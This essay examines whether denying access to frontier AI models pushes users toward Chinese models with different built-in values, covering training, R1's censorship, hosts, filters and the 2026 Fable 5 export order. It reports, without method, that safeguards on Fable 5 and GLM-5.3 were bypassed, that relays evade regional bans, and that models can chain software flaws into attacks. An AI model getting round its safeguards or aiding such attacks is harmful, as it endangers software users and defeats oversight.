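# How Denying Access to Frontier AI Models Affects Which Values Widely Used AI Systems Carry

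## How values get into a language model, and what it means to be denied one

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. ChatGPT and Claude, made by the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, run on such models. When someone asks one of them about a disputed border or a dangerous chemical, the reply reflects its developer's choices about which facts to put first, whose vocabulary to use and which requests to refuse. People usually call the resulting tendencies the model's values, without necessarily implying that the model believes anything.

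Access denial is any measure by a developer, the developer's government or the users' own government that keeps a group of people from using an AI model. It matters most for frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at the time), nearly all of which come from American or Chinese companies. People who cannot get an American model can often download a Chinese one, whose developer will have trained it under different rules. Whether this changes the values that widely used AI systems carry, and by how much, is disputed. Part of the dispute is technical and concerns where in an AI system the values are located and which of them a copy retains.

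### From raw text to trained assistant

The example throughout is the question "What is the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement?" Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, while the island has had its own government since 1949.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. A token is the unit of text in which models work, about three quarters of an English word. A model trained mostly on mainland Chinese newspapers will tend to answer a question about Taiwan in terms of separatists and reunification. One trained mostly on Taiwanese or American writing is more likely to begin with Japanese colonial rule and the decades of martial law after 1949. A model trained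 on plenty of both can answer either way, and the language or wording of the question may determine which. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that no neutral model exists even at this early stage, because the text already carries the norms and omissions of its sources.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer next trains it on example answers. If the examples about Taiwan open with the One-China principle, the model learns to open that way too.

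Then come ratings. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices as a score. The developer then adjusts the first model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the standard formulation, training that worked perfectly would give each answer a new probability of

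$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}} \cdot e^{\,\text{score}/\beta}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model has two ways of answering the Taiwan question and gives Beijing's official line one time in ten. If raters' scores favor that line by four points and β is 1, its odds rise about 55-fold, and it now turns up about 86% of the time. Scores that favor the other answer by the same margin would cut it to roughly one time in 500. The formula also shows why the original text keeps mattering: ratings can promote or bury an answer that the model was already able to give, but they cannot supply a history it never read.

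Raters' instructions come from the value specification, the written rules, laws or principles that a developer trains a model to follow. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In some training methods, a model instead of a person compares answers, using the written principles. A specification includes a refusal policy, which covers requests the model should decline, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. It may also reflect political constraints, meaning legal or commercial pressures on what the model says about governments, history or rights. For example, raters told to seek balance on contested subjects will prefer an answer about Taiwan that sets out the positions of both Beijing and Taipei, while raters working under Chinese content rules will prefer one that gives Beijing's. A specification records what the developer wanted, and the trained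 model may not fully follow it.

The example answers and ratings used in later training alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin therefore rejects the idea that this training is a removable filter over an untouched core.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked the Taiwan question of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but here it skipped the reasoning, called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and looked forward to complete reunification. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed a protest movement in 1989, it replied that it could not answer.

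Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models had not flagged as unsafe. R1 met 97.3% of them with a stock answer favorable to China, like the reunification speech, and openly refused only 2.7%. A reader who gets a refusal knows that something is missing, which is harder to notice in a fluent answer. Because the prompts were chosen for being censored, these percentages don't measure how often an ordinary user would get either response, and R1 is now an old model.

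### What the host adds

Users reach a model through a host, the company that runs it as a service, which may or may not be the developer. The host normally places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. A host might instruct a school's homework helper to give dates and treaties without opinion, and a travel company's assistant to avoid politics altogether. The same weights would then give two different answers about Taiwan. If the host also lets the model search the web, the choice of search engine affects the answer too, because the model reads the pages the engine returns before it replies.

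Filters are separate programs that inspect the question, the answer or both. According to Lin, DeepSeek's official app uses filters on the company's servers to interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan's status. Users may therefore never see the answer that the weights would have produced.

American developers use similar controls, mostly on other subjects. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes training the model to refuse prohibited help with cyberattacks and adding several checks outside the model. Classifiers check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the model generates text. In higher-risk cases, they can pause the reply while a larger model reviews the conversation, and the system withholds anything it classifies as disallowed. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account.

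### Open weights and closed models

People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The downloaded weights contain the results of training, but nothing that the host had added around the model.

| Layer | Who sets it | Does it come with the download? |
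|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Developer | Yes, as an imprint on the weights |
| Example answers and ratings | Developer | Yes, also in the weights |
| Written specification | Developer, within its country's law | Only as far as training instilled it |
| System prompt and web search | Host | No |
| Filters and account review | Host | No |

Someone who runs R1 on a private machine therefore avoids DeepSeek's filters but still gets the statement about reunification. Naseh and colleagues believed R1 was the first model in which this kind of censorship persisted in privately run copies; earlier reports had mostly concerned web chatbots. The user also loses any checks the host used against dangerous requests, and has to rebuild them or do without.

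Studies that test DeepSeek through its app measure the combined effect of weights and filters, so their results may not hold for a company that has downloaded the model. Lin points out that outsiders cannot tell which of a closed model's behaviors come from its weights and which from a filter. A company that downloads the weights can also train the model further, which a closed service mostly rules out. The resulting derivative model may have different values from the base model.

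### Forms of access denial

The most routine way to deny access is a developer's list of supported countries. OpenAI publishes one for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the company's regional ban to any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data with the state. It also feared that they would use Claude for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

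Some users get around these bans. Anthropic acknowledged that Chinese companies had kept using its services through foreign subsidiaries. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) described a network of relays that hide users' locations, with more than 10,800 servers by the lower of the article's two counts. In June, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported that China's Ministry of State Security had warned developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading on such platforms. Someone in a place where official lists suggest nobody uses Claude may still be using it, and encountering its values, through a relay. The relay's operator is also in the host's position and could add its own instructions.

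Sometimes the users' own government blocks a model. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026 over the risk of AI-generated pornography. It was the first country to do so, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Malaysia blocked Grok the same weekend, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). Both governments blocked Grok because of what it would produce, so they would have welcomed users moving to a stricter chatbot.

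The developer's government can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer to comply.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to vetted organizations only. It had shown the model to the government over the preceding month, and officials were concerned that new models were getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. In its announcement, OpenAI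 put this more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

After further testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the limited preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the Trump administration. A White House official rejected the term, said that companies alone decide on releases, and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to the order Anthropic had received. The two differ legally, but that made little difference to a programmer in Jakarta or Ohio who could not use GPT-5.6 during the preview.

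That programmer could still use GPT-5.5, just as Anthropic's other models stayed available when Fable 5 became unavailable. People denied a single new model lose some capability but can stay with the same developer and, broadly, the same value specification. A country list cuts people in excluded countries off from everything the developer offers. If denial does push people toward models with other values, country lists probably do so more than a two-week delay does.

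The most recent case affects nearly everyone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also delayed pretraining the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei still opposes halting AI development altogether, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

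Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay leaves Anthropic's current models on sale. The release pause applies only to new models, so nobody has lost a model they were using. If the pause leads users to switch to competitors, they will probably do so slowly, as competitors' newer models overtake the ones Anthropic still offers, and a few days of usage data cannot show that.

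### Four questions

Disagreements about the effects of denying access tend to be about one of four questions, and evidence on one is little help in answering the others.

Users who lose access to a model may wait, find a way around the ban, fall back on an older model from the same company or switch to another American model. Only some will take up a model trained under different political constraints. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. That is plausible, but China's internet controls also block ChatGPT, so the effect of OpenAI's own restrictions is hard to isolate. The Chinese example also doesn't show what users in Brazil or Kenya would do.

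To tell whether the models people move to behave differently, we need to compare them on questions that other models answer. A refusal from a Chinese model is not enough, because other models may refuse the same question. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, also censored about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something that would be harmful in any country.

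Whether the difference survives retraining may depend on what the retraining is for. Many organizations adapt a downloaded model before they use it, and some localize it fully, retraining and configuring it for a country's language, laws and customs. Lin calls the censorship in R1 substantial but partly editable, and cites groups that reduced its political refusals while largely preserving its abilities. Those groups set out to remove the censorship, whereas a bank that retrains the same model to handle customer complaints does not, and may never check whether the censorship remains.

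Suppose, with invented numbers, that denial causes a fifth of the people it affects to switch models, that half of those who switch end up with a version that keeps its political constraints, and that one in 500 of their questions runs into those constraints. Then one in 5,000 questions from the affected population would get a different answer. People who think mainly of programming and spreadsheets will find that negligible, but those concerned with what a schoolchild in a third country learns about Taiwan may not.

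## The view that denial spreads other developers' values

The people who warned in mid-2026 that withholding American models would help Chinese ones worried mostly about American business and influence. The claim that users would also pick up different values comes largely from an older debate about whether American companies should publish their models' weights. The two claims fit together, but hardly anyone has combined them into one argument.

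### From a cutoff to a Chinese substitute

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) contains the most detailed version of the business argument. It appeared on 1 July, less than three weeks after the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alvin Wang Graylin is a fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and Jon Rosenwasser is a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community.

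Proponents of this view argue that hundreds of millions of people have come to depend on commercial AI services, so withholding them disrupts daily work in a way that locking up enriched uranium does not. When the US government showed that such a service could become unavailable overnight, foreign governments and companies learned that relying on American AI is a risk. They argue that the rational response is to look for a supplier in another country, and that the most available alternatives are open Chinese models.

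Whether a model can be downloaded matters as much as which country it comes from. If a Brazilian ministry moved from Claude to a service hosted in Beijing, a foreign government could still cut off its access, though it would be China's instead of the United States'. If the ministry downloaded a model instead, nobody could switch it off.

On this account, a cutoff also influences people who never used the model, because they think they could lose access to their own model next. Restoring access doesn't undo that effect. The government had already reversed the Fable 5 order when Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote, and they still expected the lost trust to be hard to repair. The delay between a cutoff and its effects also makes the argument hard to test. If a ministry chooses a Chinese model in 2027 because of what happened in June 2026, usage data from summer 2026 won't include that choice.

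Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They cite three announcements from the weeks after the order: the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders; Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen; and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as carrying no export-control risk. They say that none of this was a coincidence. But Z.ai released its model the day after the order, too soon to have trained it in response, so the order affected at most the timing and the sales pitch. The announcements show what sellers thought customers feared, which is some evidence that customers had those fears but not that any of them switched models. Sakana's example also shows that a substitute need not come from China.

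They also argue that after three years of tightening American controls on advanced chips, Chinese developers had narrowed the gap with American ones, possibly because the controls forced them to build cheap models and give them away. This history may help explain why good Chinese substitutes exist, but it is less informative about who will adopt them, since a hospital in Peru that loses access to a model does not develop its own.

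### Khan, Sacks and Jamison

Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US secretary of commerce on emerging technologies, made a more cautious forecast. He had noticed many more calls for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over the AI a country relies on. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, he thought much of the world would "likely, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models" to American frontier models. This could come true even if most users don't switch, because users on the margin are already close to indifferent and a small loss of trust is enough to change their choice.

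The European Union responded to the order by stressing digital sovereignty, but Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for his country's pursuit of strategic autonomy. Graylin and Rosenwasser list the Emirates among the countries already building on Qwen, a Chinese base model. Even so, the Emirati government either had not reached the conclusion they expected or was unwilling to say so in Washington.

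David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, objected after the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. He recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by favoring innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported.

Sacks did not oppose every restriction. About two weeks earlier, he had defended the Fable 5 order. He said that a trusted partner had found a way around the model's safeguards, that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" on a "reasonable safety request." He hoped the model would return to general release as soon as possible, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. He had also welcomed a voluntary government review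 of new models once officials shortened it from 90 days to 30, because companies could then take part without delaying a release (MLex, *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). He seems to object more to routine delays than to a short suspension to repair a specific fault.

In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Mark Jamison (2026) argues that if the government stops legitimate foreign customers from buying American AI, they will buy from competitors instead. Restrictions can work for a while, he writes, but they encourage new suppliers, who tend to stay in business after the restrictions end. He thinks this is especially likely with AI because a model with more users brings its developer more data and feedback, and other companies write more software for it.

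That last mechanism is weaker for the models he is worried about, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends the developer no data unless it chooses to. The surrounding software, habits and expertise can still accumulate.

### Lost customers and changed values

Access denial may drive customers away from American companies, and it may change the values people encounter in the AI systems they use, but either can happen without the other. If a bank in Nairobi replaces Claude with Qwen to sort invoices, Anthropic loses revenue, but probably nobody encounters different values as a result. Conversely, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, so its customers could stay with an American supplier and still use weights that originated in China.

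Graylin and Rosenwasser argue only that denying access loses customers. They come closest to discussing values when they describe how Chinese regulators review models before release, but they pass over the political part of that review with the words "Whatever one thinks of the content controls." Khan predicts a preference for certain models but does not say how it would affect the people using them. Jamison writes about American influence, by which he means that countries building on American technology will adopt American technical standards, buy American products and work with American researchers. All of these claims could be true even if every model gave the same answers on political topics such as Taiwan.

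David Sacks comes close to rejecting the values claim. In July he argued that a Chinese model is "not a Chinese model anymore" once developers download it, change it and run it on their own equipment, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The China scholar Samm Sacks similarly argued in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. Both are right that a private copy need not send data to China. But running R1 on a private server would not stop it from repeating China's official line on Taiwan, although further training might.

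David Sacks has also argued that Chinese models became popular because they restrict users less, according to a July report in The Algorithm, an MIT Technology Review newsletter. The newsletter added that he was leaving aside state censorship and that he had called Anthropic's models "lobotomized" and "woke." If he is right, some people switch because they prefer the Chinese developers' refusal policies. They would then encounter different values, a change Sacks would presumably welcome.

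Most direct arguments for the values claim predate the June order. In a July 2024 op-ed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a choice between a "democratic" AI, led by the United States and its allies, and an "authoritarian" one, as Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for leading open models "founded on American values" because, it argued, open models could become global standards in parts of business and research. Neither passage explains how a model's values would reach its users.

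The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the connection to restrictions in the same month. According to its article *The AI Action Plan* (2025), needless limits on American open models would risk handing influence to Chinese alternatives that "may carry embedded authoritarian values," especially in the Global South, where it expected most people to get AI through open systems. This is nearly the complete argument, but the restrictions at issue were rules against publishing weights. The US government had not yet cut foreigners off from a closed model. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the June 2026 order its first use of export controls on an AI model. After that order, Helen Raleigh listed censorship, dependency and political leverage among the dangers of Chinese models. But her article, *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* (2026), attacks the models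 themselves, and people can fear those models without blaming American restrictions for their spread.

The most developed case for the values claim came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why it mattered whether developers built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, when software written around DeepSeek could easily switch to Llama. Zuckerberg answered that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world." He said that when Meta tried an early version of Llama in French, as he remembered it, French users told the company that the language was fine but that the model sounded like an American who had learned French. Zuckerberg said that Chinese models also had certain values in them, and that a light fine-tune (a small amount of further training) would not change that.

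He said that cultural bias probably doesn't matter when a model is doing mathematics, and that the danger with code is hidden security flaws. He worried most about language. A company that distills another developer's general language model should expect to take on its values, but he thought it could distill skills with checkable answers fairly safely.

Zuckerberg gave no test results, and he runs a company that competes with the Chinese developers. His French example also applies to Llama at least as much as to DeepSeek. He only partly answered Patel, because if switching is easy, people can drop a model whose answers they dislike. A better reply may be that people often won't notice anything to dislike in a fluent official answer like R1's.

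Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, has a different reason to doubt that switching would stay easy. She compares Chinese open models to the strategy of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, because China can offer the model, and often the infrastructure beneath it, free or at much lower cost. She told Axios that countries could end up reliant on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones. Her concern is dependence rather than censorship, but a country that cannot easily switch would also remain exposed to whatever values the models carry.

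### What must be true

The argument holds only if denial moves people who would otherwise have stayed. Price is an obvious rival explanation. Companies were already leaving expensive models for cheaper Chinese ones before Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Munga's *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026) describes African developers' choice as a practical matter of "affordability, access, and agency." Denial affects access and agency, but a developer who cannot afford an American model has little to lose when the US government withdraws it. The wish for control also predates the June order. Almost a year earlier, Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) described Chinese open models as attractive to countries worried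 about their sovereignty. So the order probably strengthened an existing motive, which fits Khan's modest forecast better than talk of a turning point.

This view also depends on the substitute being Chinese and staying available. Stanford HAI warned in December 2025 that the Chinese government's support for open-weight models might not last. In July 2026 Jamison cited reports that China was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. If China kept its best future models at home, people who had downloaded earlier ones would still have them, but those models would fall behind.

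For denial to spread another developer's values, those values must also remain in the model after its new users modify it. This requirement partly undermines the argument, because the governments most alarmed by a sudden cutoff want a national model of their own and are also the most likely to retrain whatever they download. A small company that just wants a cheap chatbot may leave the Chinese developer's choices untouched, but it has probably thought much less about sovereignty.

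Finally, people have to ask questions that bring out the difference in values. By Zuckerberg's own account, mathematics questions won't. But if AEI is right that open systems will be the main way people in poorer countries get AI, the same downloaded model may also be answering history questions in schools.

### What they would do instead

Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to "keep U.S. models open to the world" and regulate them at home. By "open" they mean available to foreigners, whether or not the weights are published. They accept that a model with strong hacking abilities could help a hostile state if its safeguards failed, and they cite China as proof that review before release need not stifle an industry. Such a review can also keep a model from users. But no business depends on an unreleased model yet, so withholding it gives customers less reason to consider their supplier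 unreliable than withdrawing a model they already use.

Jamison would still deny American AI to adversarial governments and for clear military uses, but would sell it to everyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks would rather make companies liable for harm their products cause than require government approvals. The Trump administration has tried to win allies over through diplomacy. It announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI, but Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive," which seems unlikely to reassure a government that has just lost access to a model.

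Publishing American weights would address the fear of a cutoff more directly. In August, Meta released a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, along with an essay in which Zuckerberg argued that American open models are critical to challenging Chinese ones (Nolan, 2026). He also wanted the government to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete," according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*.

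Hundreds of companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter in favor of open weights in July. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they based their case on competition, security and customers' control over their own systems, and did not mention the values in models. They acknowledged that the main drawback is that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in an open model therefore has no equivalent of the order Anthropic received.

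## The view that restrictions are worth their cost and move few users

People who defend access denial argue that a model able to help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon should not be open to everyone, even if withholding it drives some customers away. They can add that it drives away few, because people choose Chinese models because they are cheap, downloadable and good enough, and most would keep choosing them if the restrictions ended. But a substitute good enough for a company's paperwork may also be good enough for an attacker.

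### Keeping dangerous abilities from attackers

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to organizations that defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. A single flaw in a program rarely gives an attacker much (perhaps the power to overwrite one small piece of memory), so a serious attack usually chains several steps together. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the company worried most about the model's ability to both turn flaws into such steps and combine them into complete attacks. Human experts need a lot of time and money for this work, and Just Security warned that Mythos might do it within minutes or hours of finding a flaw.

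In June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone who bypassed all of Fable's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after the release, after Amazon researchers reported a way around one of Fable's safeguards.

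Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models and use them, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," S&P Global (2026) reported.

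The law firm Mayer Brown thought that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Lutnick also never explained which military intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The stated reason is a good one for keeping Mythos from Russian spies but a poor one for cutting off a Canadian accountant, unless a narrower order would have let the spies through. It might well have, since relay networks already carried Claude into China and a user's apparent location proves little.

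Anthropic disputed the evidence more than the principle. When it tested the technique in Amazon's report, it found that much weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a transparent process set out in law.

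### Excluding countries and owners

Country lists and ownership rules restrict access based on who the customer is, regardless of what the model can do. When Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-controlled firms, it was concerned about data and distillation, but also that these firms could use Claude to build applications that end up serving Chinese military and intelligence services, whatever their staff want. On this reasoning, Anthropic can ban a firm without evidence of misconduct, because the risk comes from the legal position of the firm's owners.

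Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). A company willing to risk that much revenue probably believes much of what it says about the danger. But the ban also benefits Anthropic by making it harder for rivals to train on Claude's outputs.

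Its American competitors OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which the Pentagon accuses of ties to the Chinese military, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). The sales are legal, though OpenAI said it had recently suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. When one developer excludes a firm that two others will serve, the exclusion protects little, and it also does little to push the firm toward a model with Chinese political constraints.

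Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published six weeks before the June order, proposes a more coordinated scheme. It argues that smugglers get around controls on advanced chips and that developers find ways to do more with less computing power. It recommends adding controls on inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request, so that governments could limit "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom." Cloud companies would also verify who is using frontier systems. An adversary might evade any one of these controls but would find it much harder to evade all of them at once.

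Fable 5 already has a version of the limit on queries. Its classifiers pass possible hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so someone drafting a marketing plan should rarely notice. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although it also flags more harmless coding requests. This interrupts programmers, but they can still use the model. Restricting certain requests should therefore drive away far fewer people than restricting access by nationality.

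Chatham House does not advocate American restrictions as they stand. It says that restrictions need allies to adopt them too, and that Washington's unpredictability gives those allies good reason not to depend on AI systems they don't control.

### Why people choose Chinese models

Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) describes two companies that built on Chinese models. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters announced an in-house model, developed from Alibaba's Qwen, for document review that it had previously done with Claude. Harvey, a legal technology firm whose backers include OpenAI, built its new model on Kimi K3. By then Fable 5 had been back on sale for nearly two months. Thomson Reuters' technology chief, Joel Hron, attributed his company's choice to cost and to how well a smaller model can do after specialized training.

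After a seven-month investigation that included internal records from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party similarly concluded that cost, customization and near-frontier performance were driving adoption of Chinese models, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price buyers wanted. The committees regard Chinese models as a threat on the scale of Huawei, so they had no motive to overstate the models' appeal. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These tasks don't obviously require the most capable model in the world.

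Chinese models were also gaining users before the order, which fits this view. American companies on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had been sending more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, four months before the order (Quartz, 2026). By March, Chinese developers' practice of publishing weights and charging little had already sped up adoption worldwide, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a study from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

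Price can also keep a company with American models. Jon Gordner, who runs a software startup, told NPR that saving a few dollars wasn't worth two or three weeks of fixing a cheaper model's mistakes (Michigan Public, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). But he also said that Anthropic and OpenAI were subsidizing their subscriptions. Once the discounts ended, he said, it would make more sense to look at Chinese models, so a price rise would be his reason for switching.

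Defenders of restriction can also point to the older American models that stayed on sale during the June order. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out that month, but its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. Customers could still use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so those who lost Fable 5 and wanted the most capable model left had little reason to switch to a Chinese one. In *Mythos Frontier AI Model Restrictions are Lifted*, the security writer Matthew Rosenquist suggests making this arrangement permanent through an "N-1" rule that restricts the latest models and leaves the previous generation open. This defense doesn't apply to country lists.

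These examples are limited evidence that denial moves few users, because most of the companies are American or do much of their business in the United States. They are the customers least likely to fear a US export order, and their reasons may not apply to a ministry in Brazil.

The other problem is that developers may want a downloadable model because they fear a cutoff. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that developers rank openness, alongside performance, near the top of their reasons for choosing a model. Some want to customize the model or save money, but others want protection from a cutoff, which Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics called "a big advantage to open models" in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. A survey that recorded "openness" as the reason for switching would therefore include some people who switched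 because of access restrictions.

Price and openness also influenced where users went after an actual cutoff. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers turned to open models, which at the time mostly meant Meta's, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025). The cutoff did make them switch, but to another American model. Programmers cut off in 2026 would probably choose a Chinese one, because the best open models are now Chinese. The argument from price and openness is therefore convincing about people who have already left to save money, few of whom would return if restrictions ended, but less convincing about people whom a future restriction might push out.

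### When the substitute is also dangerous

If ordinary customers can replace an American model in an afternoon, criminals can too. Six days after the order, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter in which four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether open-weight models that anyone could still use had the same or similar capabilities. More than 80 security leaders had already called for the order's reversal. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, they argued that comparable capability existed elsewhere, so the order mainly took tools away from defenders. Mozilla's Firefox team, for example, had fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in a single release.

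The best reply from defenders of restriction is that whether a model is "good enough" depends on the task. Qwen may be good enough to review contracts but unable to build a complete attack on a bank. An attacker who has to settle for a weaker model is then less dangerous, even if switching was easy. This argument was strong in June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, before Mythos Preview. Someone who couldn't get Mythos and downloaded GLM-5.2 would have had a model with roughly the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models before the jump that alarmed the company.

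The argument had weakened by September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. Z.ai had shown some caution in August by limiting access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Within about a month, the US government was assessing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model.

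GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models, by six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that lag holds steady, any newly dangerous ability will still be scarce for about half a year before anyone can download it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say that nobody can assume a safe six-month lag in hacking any longer. But their main example is GLM-5.3 matching Mythos Preview after five months, so they and Barry disagree mostly about whether half a year is long enough to be safe.

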